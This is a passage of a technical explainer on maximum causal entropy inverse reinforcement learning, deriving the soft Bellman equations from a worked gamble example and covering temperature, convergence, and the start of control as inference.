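# Maximum causal entropy and the duality between inverse reinforcement learning and control as inference

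## Rewards, policies and the problem of inferring one from the other

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what someone wants, represented as a reward, from what they do. The reward is a numerical score for each step of a task. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from the reward and looks for behaviour that earns a high total. Maximum causal entropy IRL, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey introduced in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010), chooses the most random behaviour that still agrees with the observations. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) calls it the most popular formulation of IRL. The same equations also appear in planning, where the reward is already known.

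People can often do a task well without being able to write down how they score it. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the example of highway driving, in which a driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and much else. Both could drive competently, but neither believed they could confidently state the right weights. The weights can instead be learned from drivers, and this now works at scale. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters as the largest published application they know of. It was trained on 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

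### Markov decision processes and Bellman's equation

The usual setting for both problems is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a transition probability P(s′|s,a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *A Practitioner's Guide to Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Heim, 2019) uses the example of ships sailing to a port. The state is a ship's position on a grid, and the actions are the four compass directions. A ship that steers north may move one cell north, move two cells north or stay where it was. Reaching the port earns a large positive reward, and every other move earns a small negative one.

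A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action in each state. The return is the sum of rewards along a path, with the reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The planner usually tries to maximize the expected return.

According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, discounting keeps the total reward finite when a task never ends, and it favours getting things done sooner. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction stops at the next step, so with γ = 0.95 it lasts about 20 steps on average. A task with a known, fixed length needs no discounting, so γ can be 1.

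Two value functions keep track of expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state s onwards, and Q(s,a) is the expected return after first taking action a there. Each policy has its own V and Q. For the best possible policy, they satisfy Bellman's equation:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a)

The first line adds the immediate reward to the average value of wherever the action leads. The second takes the value of the best action. A planner can start from any guess for V, compute Q from it, take the maximum over actions to get a new V, and repeat. When γ is below 1, each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the guesses converge on a single solution, though at γ = 0.99 the error can take about 69 rounds to halve. The optimal policy is then to take the action with the highest Q in each state, which makes it deterministic unless actions tie.

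### A sure payoff against a gamble

A very small decision problem is enough to test most of what follows. A demonstrator, the person or agent whose behaviour an observer records, chooses once between a safe action and a gamble. The safe action has a payoff of 1, and the gamble has a payoff of +2 or −2 with equal chance. The reward is θ times the payoff. The true value of θ is 1, but the observer does not know this.

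This example can be written as a Markov decision process whose starting state has two actions, one safe and one a gamble. The safe action leads to a state where the demonstrator receives a reward of 1. The gamble leads to a state with reward +2 or a state with reward −2, each with probability ½. Every path has two steps, and the discount factor γ is 1. By Bellman's equation, the safe action has a Q-value of 1 and the gamble has a Q-value of ½ · 2 + ½ · (−2) = 0. A strict maximiser would therefore always take the safe action, which gives the starting state a value of 1.

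The demonstrator takes the action with reward 1 73.1% of the time and earns 0.731 on average, which is 0.269 less than it would earn by always taking that action. An observer who wants to recover θ has to account for the times the demonstrator chooses otherwise.

### Entropy, divergence, likelihood and a soft maximum

The tools for handling random behaviour come from statistics and information theory. All logarithms here are natural ones.

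Shannon entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(x) log p(x), measures how uncertain a random choice is. A fair coin has entropy 0.693, the demonstrator's 73.1/26.9 split has 0.582, and a choice that never varies has 0. The principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist E. T. Jaynes introduced in 1957, is to choose the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit the evidence, since any other would include a regularity for which there is no evidence. Causal entropy is a version for sequences of actions, in which the uncertainty of each action is calculated given only what the agent knew when taking it.

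The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)], measures how poorly a distribution q approximates a distribution p. It is zero only when the two are identical. The order matters, since the divergence is 0.111 when a fair coin is used to approximate the demonstrator and 0.120 when the demonstrator is used to approximate a fair coin. If q rules out something that p allows, the divergence is infinite, as happens when an observer models this demonstrator as a strict maximiser.

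The same point can be seen in a model's likelihood, which is the probability of the observed choices under that model. For ten choices in a given order, seven safe and three gambles, the likelihood is about 0.0022 if the chance of a safe choice is 73.1% and about 0.0010 if it is 50%. Under a strict maximiser with positive θ, the likelihood is exactly zero, and it would still be zero with a single gamble among a million choices.

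Log-sum-exp is a smooth approximation to the maximum. It exponentiates a list of numbers, adds the results and takes the logarithm. For the values 1 and 0 it gives log(e¹ + e⁰) ≈ 1.313, and for 10 and 0 it gives about 10.00005. With two or more numbers, the result always exceeds the maximum, by at most the logarithm of how many numbers there are, and the excess shrinks as the gap between the largest number and the rest grows. Ziebart and colleagues call this function "softmax", but Rawat and Rust, like much of machine learning, use that word for a formula that turns values into choice probabilities.

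### Too many rewards, and too few

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the inverse problem as extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour. They named degeneracy as a key issue in every version of it they studied, because many different rewards make the same policy optimal. The plainest culprit is a reward of zero everywhere. Every policy then earns the same total, so every policy is optimal and the zero reward "explains" anything the demonstrator might do. Any other constant reward does as well, so long as all paths have the same length. (If they do not, a positive constant favours dawdling.)

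Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling a reward never changes which policy is best, and neither does potential shaping, which adds to the reward the discounted change in some function of the state. But as Gleave and Toyer note, many other differences change the best policy, perhaps only in states that the demonstrator never visited. Records of ships that never enter a certain strait contain little information about how their captains would act inside it, and two rewards that agree everywhere else may favor opposite actions there. Asking people to compare options directly can settle such cases, but it requires more work from them.

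If the demonstrator does not always choose the same action in a given state, strict optimality has the opposite problem, because hardly any reward fits. Rawat and Rust point out that Bellman's equation generically gives one best action in each state, so a mixed policy cannot in general be optimal, although most policies that researchers estimate from data are mixed. In the gambling example, any positive θ, whether 0.01 or 1,000, makes it optimal always to take the safe action, and any negative θ makes it optimal always to gamble. A 73.1% mixture is optimal only if θ = 0, which makes every policy optimal, so an observer who assumes strict optimality would conclude that the demonstrator does not care about money.

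Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey tested the effect of assuming that demonstrations are optimal when they are noisy. They took an optimal controller for hovering a simulated helicopter, added noise to its choice of actions, and recorded five flights of 100 time steps each. Maximum margin planning, a rival to maximum causal entropy, looks for a cost function under which the demonstrations have lower cost than the alternatives. The controller that was optimal for the cost function it learned did poorly on the true one. They attributed this to the lack of any cost function whose optimal trajectory matched the noisy flights.

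There are at least two ways to address this problem. Econometricians, whose models of sequential choice developed separately from IRL, still assume that the chooser strictly maximises, but that the observer sees only part of what the chooser sees. A deterministic choice can then look random to the observer. Maximum causal entropy IRL instead makes the policy itself random, so an occasional gamble is unlikely but always possible.

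### Feature expectations

An observer usually describes each step of the data with a list of features, φ(s,a), that might matter to the demonstrator. The reward is then a weighted sum of these features, r(s,a) = θ · φ(s,a), where θ holds one weight for each feature. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled the routes of 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers with 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of hard left turns.

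The feature expectations of a policy are the average total of each feature along the paths that it produces, discounted in the same way as the reward:

μ(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ,aₜ)]

Because the reward is linear in the features, the weights factor out of the expectation, and the expected return of any policy is θ · μ(π). Abbeel and Ng saw that if an imitator's feature expectations equal the demonstrator's, the two earn the same expected return under the demonstrator's true weights, whatever those weights are, so the imitator doesn't have to learn them.

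If an imitator nearly matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, μ_E, its return is also close to the demonstrator's. The gap in return is |θ · (μ(π) − μ_E)|, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most the length of θ times the distance between μ(π) and μ_E. If θ has length 1 or less, an imitator whose feature expectations lie within ε of the demonstrator's loses at most ε. In the gambling example, the only feature is the payoff, and the demonstrator's feature expectation is 0.731. An imitator that plays safe 70% of the time has a feature expectation of 0.700, so its return is lower by 0.031 times θ.

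In practice the observer has a finite number of recorded paths and must estimate μ_E from them. Abbeel and Ng proved that their own matching algorithm comes within ε of the demonstrator's return with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of paths is at least

2k / (ε(1 − γ))² · log(2k/δ)

where k is the number of features. For five features, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that comes to about 530,000 paths. The bound covers the worst case and says nothing about how few might do. Its more encouraging side is that the number of features barely matters compared with the accuracy wanted: halving ε quadruples the requirement, while doubling k only slightly more than doubles it.

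The guarantee depends heavily on choosing the right features. Suppose the demonstrator had a third option, a sure payoff of 0.5. Taking the sure 1 on 46.2% of occasions and the sure 0.5 on the other 53.8% also yields 0.731 on average with no risk of a loss, whereas the original mixture loses 2 about 13% of the time. The two mixtures are equally good for someone who cares only about average payoff, but not for someone who hates losing, and an observer who did not include "lost money" as a feature would miss the difference. Abbeel and Ng did show that if the true reward differs from a weighted sum of the features by a small amount at each step, the imitator's shortfall is proportionately small.

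Even with the right features, matching feature expectations may not determine the policy or the reward weights. As the third option shows, many policies can share the same feature expectations. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm matches the demonstrator's by collecting several policies, each optimal for some guess at θ, and drawing one at random at the start of each run. For a single choice, this is as good as any other mixture, but over long drives it could produce a driver who is cautious all day on some days and reckless all day on others, which may resemble nobody in the data. The weights also remain unknown. Abbeel and Ng state that their method need not recover the true reward, which they didn't need because their goal was good imitation. Learning what the demonstrator values, or predicting what the demonstrator would do somewhere new, requires more than matching feature expectations.

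Maximum causal entropy IRL chooses the most random of the matching policies, as measured by causal entropy, and the same calculation gives weights for the features. Its equations resemble Bellman's, with log-sum-exp in place of the maximum. A planner who already has a reward can use them to compute a policy. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) showed that this kind of planning is also a form of probabilistic inference. The inference is exact when actions have deterministic outcomes. Otherwise it is variational, meaning a search for the best fit within a restricted family of distributions. This raises the question of how the same equations can be used both to compute a policy and to infer a reward from behavior.

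## From causal entropy to the soft Bellman equations

For a single choice, Jaynes's principle is enough without modification. In the gambling example with the third option, a sure payoff of 0.5, several distributions match the average payoff of 0.731, which is all the observer knows. The original mixture of the sure 1 and the gamble has an entropy of 0.582, and the matching mixture of the two sure payoffs has an entropy of 0.690. The matching distribution with the highest entropy, 0.931, assigns 59.2% to the sure 1, 27.8% to the sure 0.5 and 13.0% to the gamble. Ziebart and colleagues call such a distribution "the least committed" one that fits. Each option's probability is proportional to exp(1.52 · x), where x is its expected payoff and 1.52 is the only coefficient that gives an average of 0.731.

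Measuring the uncertainty in a sequence of choices requires accounting for what the demonstrator learns along the way. A ship's captain chooses the second heading after seeing where the first one led, but before seeing where the second will lead. The uncertainty in the captain's choices depends on which of these outcomes the observer treats as known.

### What the demonstrator knew at the time

Statisticians who predict one set of variables from another usually maximise conditional entropy, which is the uncertainty left in the first set once they know the whole of the second. This recipe produces conditional random fields, long a standard tool for labelling the words of a sentence, and it suits that task because the whole sentence is there from the start. Applied to a sequence of actions A and a sequence of states S, both T steps long, it uses the conditional probability

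P(A|S) = Πₜ P(aₜ | s₀ … s_T₋₁, a₀ … aₜ₋₁)

Here each action may depend on every state on the path, including those that come after it. Ziebart and colleagues replaced this with causally conditioned probability, which Gerhard Kramer had defined in a 1998 thesis on information theory:

P(A‖S) = Πₜ P(aₜ | s₀ … sₜ, a₀ … aₜ₋₁)

The double bar marks the causal version, in which only the states up to time t appear. Causal entropy is the expected value of −log P(A‖S). In a Markov decision process the policy needs only the current state and the time, so this comes to

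H(A‖S) = E[−Σₜ log πₜ(aₜ|sₜ)]

A third candidate is the entropy of the whole path, states and actions together. Gleave and Toyer split it into the causal entropy and the sum of H(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ), the randomness that the environment adds after each action. In the original gambling example, with two actions, the three measures give very different values.

| Entropy | Value for the demonstrator | Policy with the most of it, if there is nothing to match |
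|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 0 | every policy ties |
| Causal | 0.582 | safe 50% of the time |
| Whole path | 0.769 | safe 33% of the time |

The conditional entropy is zero because the payoff reveals the action. A payoff of 1 means the safe action, and +2 or −2 means the gamble. This holds for every policy, so maximising conditional entropy gives no reason to prefer one policy to another. The path entropy includes the coin toss inside the gamble, which adds 0.269 · 0.693 = 0.186. Maximising it therefore favours the gamble only because its outcome is uncertain, a bias that Gleave and Toyer warn against. Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the demonstrator's choices. If every action has a certain outcome, path entropy and causal entropy are equal because the environment adds no randomness.

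Kramer's definition builds on directed information, which James Massey developed in 1990 to measure influence in one direction. The directed information from states to actions is the ordinary entropy of the actions minus their causal entropy. For the demonstrator it is 0.582 − 0.582 = 0, because the demonstrator always chooses from the same starting state. Ordinary mutual information would be 0.582, because it also counts the action's influence on the payoff.

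Ziebart and colleagues tested whether the difference matters for prediction. They simulated three agents on a four-by-four grid. Each agent had its own probability of moving successfully and its own preference for being near or away from each of the others. The agents followed optimal policies for a planning horizon drawn at random. Ziebart and colleagues trained the models on five runs of 40 steps and tested their predictions on a sixth, under six settings. The causal model consistently predicted better than a conditional random field that averaged over future states. They attribute the gap to the random field's treatment of chance, which in effect lets an agent choose its next state by accepting a penalty. The result supports the choice of entropy, but it has little bearing on how people behave because the agents were artificial and nearly optimal.

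### From the constraints to the equations

Ziebart and colleagues assume that the observer knows the transition probabilities and that features add up along a path. Their problem is to find the policy that solves

maximise H(A‖S)

subject to μ(π) = μ_E, and Σₐ πₜ(a|s) = 1 for every state and time

The derivation below follows Gleave and Toyer, who allow for discounting. They discount the entropy of each action in the same way as its reward, so H(A‖S) = E[−Σₜ γᵗ log πₜ(aₜ|sₜ)].

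The first step is to form the Lagrangian, which moves the constraints into the objective and gives each one a multiplier. The vector θ holds the multipliers for the features, and κₜ(s) is the multiplier for the requirement that probabilities in state s at time t sum to 1:

L = H(A‖S) + θ · (μ(π) − μ_E) + Σₜ,ₛ κₜ(s) · (Σₐ πₜ(a|s) − 1)

The next step is to differentiate with respect to a single action probability, πₜ(a|s). It affects the entropy and the features only on paths that reach s at time t, so their derivatives carry the factor ρₜ(s) = γᵗ · P(sₜ = s):

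∂L/∂πₜ(a|s) = κₜ(s) + ρₜ(s) · [θ · φ(s,a) − log πₜ(a|s) − 1 + Fₜ(s,a)]

Fₜ(s,a) stands for everything that follows the action, which is the expected discounted sum of θ · φ − log π over all later steps. Setting the derivative to zero, dividing by ρₜ(s) and rearranging gives

log πₜ(a|s) = [θ · φ(s,a) + Fₜ(s,a)] − [1 − κₜ(s)/ρₜ(s)]

(The division requires ρₜ(s) to be positive. If no policy can reach a state, what the policy would do there has no effect on the problem, and the formula fills it in by convention.)

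The first bracket depends on the action and the second does not. Calling them Qₜ(s,a) and Vₜ(s) turns the equation into

πₜ(a|s) = exp(Qₜ(s,a) − Vₜ(s))

The probabilities in each state must sum to 1, which settles V:

Vₜ(s) = log Σₐ exp Qₜ(s,a)

So log-sum-exp enters simply because probabilities have to sum to 1. What remains is to simplify Fₜ. From the next state s′ and next action a′ onwards, the sum is Qₜ₊₁(s′,a′) − log πₜ₊₁(a′|s′). Since log π = Q − V, this difference equals Vₜ₊₁(s′), whichever action comes next. Averaging over next states gives

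Qₜ(s,a) = θ · φ(s,a) + γ · Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′)

At the last step there is no future, and Q is just θ · φ(s,a).

The equations for Q and V are the soft Bellman equations. Ziebart and colleagues proved the undiscounted version as their Theorem 1, using log Z notation in place of Q and V. Bloem and Bambos (2014), in *Infinite time horizon maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning*, extended the equations to discounted tasks with no final step. For a task of fixed length, a single backward pass from the last step solves them, a procedure known as soft value iteration.

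In the gambling example with θ = 1, each of the three payoff states has a single action, so its soft value is just its reward, which is 1, 2 or −2. The soft Bellman equations take an ordinary average over chance outcomes, so the soft Q-values at the start are 1 for the safe action and 0 for the gamble, the same as the ordinary Q-values. The equations combine the values of actions with a log-sum-exp, which gives the starting state a soft value of log(e¹ + e⁰) = 1.313. The safe action therefore has probability exp(1 − 1.313) = 0.731, exactly the probability with which the demonstrator chooses it.

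By the same equations, the probability of a path is the product of its transition probabilities and the factors exp(Q − V) at each step. Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2024), in *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework*, point to several papers that use the exponential of the reward instead, which is not correct in general when outcomes are uncertain. Their correction keeps exp(Q) but drops V, which is also not correct in general because V varies from state to state.

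### How the multipliers become reward weights

In the problem that Ziebart and colleagues posed, the observer looks for the most random behaviour with certain averages. The problem contains no reward, yet θ ends up exactly where the reward weights appear in Bellman's equation.

A constraint's multiplier measures how fast the maximum entropy falls as the constraint tightens. With two actions and one feature, requiring an average payoff of 0.731 forces the policy to play safe 73.1% of the time, so the constraint alone determines the policy. The multiplier is still informative, because the entropy changes with the required average. Raising that average by 0.01, to 0.741, lowers the entropy by about 0.01, from 0.582 to 0.572. At this point the entropy falls by one unit per unit of payoff, so θ is 1. The demonstrator therefore behaves as if a unit of payoff and a unit of randomness were equally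 valuable.

The value of θ depends on the available options as well as on the average. When the sure 0.5 is also available, the same average of 0.731 gives θ = 1.52, because a policy that spreads some of its choices onto this mediocre option needs a stronger preference for money to keep its average that high. Gleave and Toyer write that the likeness to Bellman's equations makes one "(somewhat) justified" in reading θ as reward weights. The qualification is fair, because the mathematics shows only that θ acts as a reward within this model. Whether θ is what a person wants depends on whether the person chooses as the model describes.

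The equations give a policy for any θ, but the observer still has to find the θ whose policy matches the demonstrator's feature expectations. The observer searches for it using the difference between those expectations and the current policy's.

### Convex in some variables and not in others

In a convex problem, the average of two solutions that meet the constraints also meets them, and any local optimum is global. Ziebart and colleagues' proof relies on the maximum causal entropy problem being convex, while Gleave and Toyer write that it "is not convex in general". The two descriptions differ because they write the same problem in different variables.

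Suppose that a demonstrator can go or stop, and after going can go or stop once more. The only feature is whether it goes twice, which it does in a quarter of its runs. If p is the probability of going at the first step and q the probability at the second, a policy matches the demonstrator when p · q = ¼. The policies p = 1, q = ¼ and p = ¼, q = 1 both satisfy this constraint. Their average, p = q = 0.625, does not, because it results in going twice in 39% of runs. The set of matching policies is curved because the constraint multiplies the action probabilities.

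Suppose the demonstrator tosses a coin before each run to decide which of the two policies to follow. It still goes twice in a quarter of its runs. It behaves exactly like a single policy with p = 0.625 and q = 0.4, which happens to be the matching policy with the highest entropy. Averaging whole runs preserves the features, unlike averaging action probabilities.

The probability of a path is P(A‖S) times a factor that describes the environment, which the observer already knows. Averaging causally conditioned distributions therefore averages the path probabilities in the same way, and every feature expectation is linear in P(A‖S). The causal entropy is concave in P(A‖S), so maximising it under linear feature constraints is a convex problem. Tirinzoni, Chen and colleagues used the same method in *Policy-Conditioned Uncertainty Sets for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2018), where the unknown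 was the environment. Their feature constraints were not convex in the step-by-step transition probabilities, so they optimised over causally conditioned distributions instead.

There is one such probability for every pair of state and action sequences, and the number of pairs grows exponentially with the length of the task. A more compact choice is the occupancy measure x(s,a), the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action a in state s. Valid occupancy measures satisfy a linear equation of flow, in which the visits to a state equal those from starting there plus the discounted arrivals from elsewhere:

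Σₐ x(s,a) = P₀(s) + γ · Σₛ′,ₐ′ P(s|s′,a′) · x(s′,a′)

P₀ is the distribution over starting states. The feature expectations, Σ x(s,a) · φ(s,a), are also linear in x. The entropy is −Σ x(s,a) · log[x(s,a)/x(s)], where x(s) is the sum of x(s,a) over actions and x(s,a)/x(s) is the policy. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) draws the same contrast for a wider family of problems, which are in general non-convex in the policy but convex in the occupancy measure.

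*Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) relies on Ho and Ermon's 2016 result that this entropy is strictly concave. Two different occupancy measures therefore cannot both maximize it, so the problem has at most one solution. The entropy is strictly concave only over measures that satisfy the flow equation. For arbitrary tables of counts, multiplying every entry by the same positive number multiplies the entropy by that number, so the entropy changes linearly and is not strictly concave.

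This change of variables is needed for tasks without end because, as Anahtarci and colleagues explain, the infinite problem cannot be posed over the probabilities of whole paths, but discounted visit counts remain finite. They used occupancy measures to make their version convex and to guarantee a rate of convergence. Path entropy can cause trouble even in shorter tasks. According to *Task-Guided IRL in POMDPs that Scales* (2023), maximising it in Markov decision processes is a non-convex problem, whereas maximising causal entropy can be posed as a convex one.

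### When a finite set of weights exists

The derivation assumed that some finite θ enforces the constraints. To guarantee this, Ziebart and colleagues use Slater's condition, a standard test in convex optimisation, which here has two requirements.

First, some policy must be able to produce the demonstrator's feature expectations. Luck in the data can make this impossible. Suppose an observer records ten payoffs, seven from safe choices and three from gambles that the demonstrator won. The average payoff is 1.3, but no policy in this problem has an expected payoff above 1, so none can match it. Using the known odds instead of the recorded outcomes fixes this. Each gamble then counts as 0, the average falls to 0.7, and the policy with θ = log(7/3) ≈ 0.85 matches it.

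The second requirement is full support, meaning that the solution gives every available action a positive probability. This is necessary because exp(Q − V) is never zero. If the demonstrator plays safe ten times out of ten, only a policy that never gambles matches the average of 1. As θ rises, the model's policy approaches this one but never reaches it. Ziebart and colleagues suggest requiring the constraints to hold only within a small margin. With a margin of 0.05, the most random acceptable policy plays safe 95% of the time, and θ is only 2.94. Loosening the constraints like this is equivalent to penalising large weights, as Tirinzoni and colleagues note for their own problem.

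The second condition can fail in ordinary cases. Anahtarci and colleagues simulated malware spreading through a large population of agents, each of which could repair itself or do nothing. In the equilibrium they computed, healthy agents chose repair 39% of the time and infected agents always did. Their method recovered repair rates of 39.07% for healthy agents and 100% for infected ones from the feature expectations alone. No finite weights can give exactly 100%, so the search must have stopped once the remaining mismatch was small, and the figure must be rounded.

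### A guarantee about prediction

So far the preference for high entropy rests only on Jaynes's argument. Ziebart and colleagues' Theorem 3 provides a second justification, which extends earlier work by Grünwald and Dawid to sequences of actions. The theorem concerns log-loss, a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is small when a confident forecast is right and large when it is wrong.

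The theorem describes a game in which a forecaster predicts each action from what has happened so far, while an adversary chooses the demonstrator's behavior, subject to the known feature expectations. The maximum causal entropy policy is the forecast that minimizes the worst-case expected loss.

The three-option example shows why. The forecast of 59.2%, 27.8% and 13.0% has a loss of 0.524 if the demonstrator takes the sure 1, 1.282 for the sure 0.5 and 2.039 for the gamble. A demonstrator who matches the known average payoff gives the forecaster an average loss of 0.931, whether they mix only the sure 1 and the gamble or only the two sure payoffs. This is because the loss for each option is a constant minus 1.52 times its expected payoff, so the average loss depends only on the average payoff. The adversary therefore gains nothing by choosing one matching behaviour over another. In a longer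 task without discounting, the losses V − Q add up along the path, and the intermediate soft values cancel because each Q contains the average of the next V. The total is the starting state's soft value minus θ · μ_E, which is again the same for every demonstrator who matches.

Any other forecast does worse against at least one possible demonstrator. If the demonstrator's true probabilities are the maximum-entropy ones, a different forecast has a loss of 0.931 plus the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the forecast. A forecast that puts all its probability on the mixture of the sure 1 and the gamble has a loss of only 0.582 if it is right, but an infinite loss the first time the demonstrator takes the sure 0.5.

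*Maximum Causal Entropy Correlated Equilibria for Markov Games* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2011) describes a related guarantee for games as a betting strategy with the best worst-case growth. In the example, a gambler could bet all their money across the three options in proportion to the forecast, with a correct bet returning three times its stake. Their wealth would grow by about 18% a round in the long run, whichever matching demonstrator they faced.

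This is a good reason to use the policy as a cautious forecast, but it is not evidence about psychology. The policy would still assign a 13% probability of gambling to a demonstrator who only ever takes sure payoffs. The forecaster is hedging because the average payoff alone cannot rule out a gambler, not because they have found a taste for risk or a tendency to slip. The guarantee also depends on the features and on the transition probabilities being right. An observer who had recorded how often the demonstrator lost money could hedge less and predict better.

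### The same policy when the reward is known

A planner who already knows the reward has a fixed θ. The term θ · μ_E in the Lagrangian is then a constant, and leaving it out gives

E[Σₜ γᵗ · (r(sₜ,aₜ) − log πₜ(aₜ|sₜ))]

Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning maximises the expected return plus the causal entropy, and its solution satisfies the same soft Bellman equations as in maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning. The planner starts with the reward parameters θ and solves these equations to find the policy. The observer starts with feature expectations and solves the equations repeatedly, adjusting θ until the policy reproduces those expectations.

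For a planner, one gap in the derivation still needs closing. The problem is not convex in the action probabilities, so a zero derivative might in principle mark something other than the best policy. The following identity rules this out. For the soft Q-values in any one state, and any probabilities π over its actions,

Σₐ π(a) · [Q(a) − log π(a)] = V − KL(π‖π*)

where π*(a) = exp(Q(a) − V). The left side is the expected value of the choice plus its entropy. The divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so V is the highest total available and only π* attains it. At the last step this proves that the soft policy is the best one. At the step before, the soft values just computed serve as the payoffs for reaching each state, and the same argument applies, and so on back to the start.

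In the gambling example, π* has an expected reward of 0.731 and an entropy of 0.582, which add up to the soft value of 1.313. Always playing safe has an expected reward of 1 and no entropy, for a total of 1. Choosing by a fair coin has an expected reward of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.693, for a total of 1.193. This total is 0.120 below the soft value, and the difference equals the divergence between the fair coin and the demonstrator.

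Soft values include later entropy, so an action has a higher soft value if it leads to more choices. Suppose the safe action led to a further choice between two buttons, each with the same payoff of 1. Ordinary Bellman values would not change, but the soft Q of the safe action would rise by log 2 to 1.693, and its probability would rise from 73.1% to 84.5%.

### Temperature

Most planners want to set how much randomness is worth. They multiply the entropy by a temperature α, which changes the equations to

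V(s) = α · log Σₐ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

The equation for Q stays the same. In the gambling example, with θ = 1, the temperature has the following effect.

| Temperature α | Chance of the safe action | Soft value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 1.000005 |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 1.063 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.313 |
| 2 | 62.2% | 1.948 |
| 10 | 52.5% | 7.444 |

At α = 10, nearly all of the soft value is a bonus for randomness, so a soft value does not measure how much reward the policy will earn.

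Only the ratio of reward to temperature affects the policy. *A Note on Optimization Formulations of Markov Decision Processes* (2020) therefore sets the temperature to 1, since rescaling the rewards has the same effect as changing it. An observer cannot distinguish a demonstrator with θ = 1 and α = 1 from one with θ = 2 and α = 2, because they behave the same way. If the observer fixes α at 1, a large θ may reflect strong preferences or merely consistent choices.

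As α approaches zero, log-sum-exp approaches the maximum, and the soft Bellman equations become the ordinary ones. Levine describes the same limit as letting the rewards grow infinitely large. With n actions in each state, the discounted entropy of any policy is at most log n/(1 − γ). Because the soft policy maximises return plus α times entropy, its return is at most α · log n/(1 − γ) below the best possible. For a ship with four headings, γ = 0.95 and α = 0.01, this bound is about 0.28. If several policies are optimal, the soft policy approaches the most random of them, because even a tiny entropy bonus breaks the tie.

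### Convergence when the task has no end

An infinite-horizon problem has no last step from which to start the backward pass, so the planner starts from a guess at the value function and repeats the update, as with the ordinary Bellman equation. With discounting, this still converges. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) prove the corresponding convergence result for the ordinary Bellman equation of a fixed policy in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*.

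In the soft Bellman equations, if two guesses for V differ by at most d in every state, the Q-values computed from them differ by at most γ · d. Adding a constant to every Q adds the same constant to their log-sum-exp, and raising any Q raises the log-sum-exp, so the new values of V also differ by at most γ · d. Because of this contraction, the soft equations have exactly one solution. *Interaction-limited Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the contraction to compute that solution by soft value iteration. At γ = 0.95, about 135 rounds are enough to reduce the error a thousandfold.

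Without a discount, the method can fail in a way that ordinary planning cannot. Suppose a ship is penalized 0.5 for every move and always has two moves that keep it at sea. An ordinary planner would head for port. But choosing at random between the two moves adds 0.693 of entropy per step, which is more than the penalty, so at temperature α = 1 a soft planner gains by sailing forever and the soft value is infinite. A low enough temperature or a large enough penalty per move would prevent this.

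Another approach to endless tasks is to maximise the average per step instead of a discounted total. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) uses a similar duality argument to derive soft Bellman equations for this case, though these equations determine the values only up to a constant. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward*, Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026) note that without discounting the errors no longer have to shrink at every round. They restore convergence by assuming that the next-state distributions for all states and actions share a common part. Subtracting this part leaves transition probabilities that sum to less than 1, which has much the same effect as a discount factor.

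### From tables to neural networks

All of this assumes the planner can list every state and action. In 2017 and 2018, Haarnoja and colleagues introduced soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic, which approximate the soft values and the policy with neural networks. This lets them handle continuous actions such as motor torques. Soft actor-critic is still the starting point for newer methods.

Most maximum-entropy methods draw actions from a Gaussian distribution, which has a single peak. The best policy at a positive temperature may have several peaks, since it spreads its choices over every good option. *FLAG* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a flow model, a network that turns random noise into actions and can represent several peaks. In one demonstration, a point had to move to any of four symmetrically placed targets. FLAG learned to use the different routes with only two sampled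 actions per estimate, while the rival methods failed with eight or fewer. It also outperformed other maximum-entropy methods with similarly flexible policies on control tasks with many action dimensions. Kim and colleagues derive the maximum-entropy objective by treating planning as probabilistic inference, without matching any features.

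## Planning as inference, and the correction it needs when outcomes are uncertain

Probabilistic inference normally means working out what probably led to an observation. A planner can use the same methods by pretending to have observed that every step of a task went well, then inferring which actions probably came before. This approach, called control as inference, lets planners borrow the many inference methods that statisticians have developed. The usual reference is Levine's tutorial. The approach gives exactly the soft Bellman equations when every action has a certain outcome. When outcomes are uncertain, however, it produces an agent that acts as if it will be lucky, and recovering those equations requires changing the inference problem.

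### Conditioning on success

Levine's model takes the states and actions of a Markov decision process and adds one optimality variable Oₜ for each step. This is an invented yes/no variable whose probability of "yes" depends on the reward:

p(Oₜ = yes | s,a) = exp(r(s,a))

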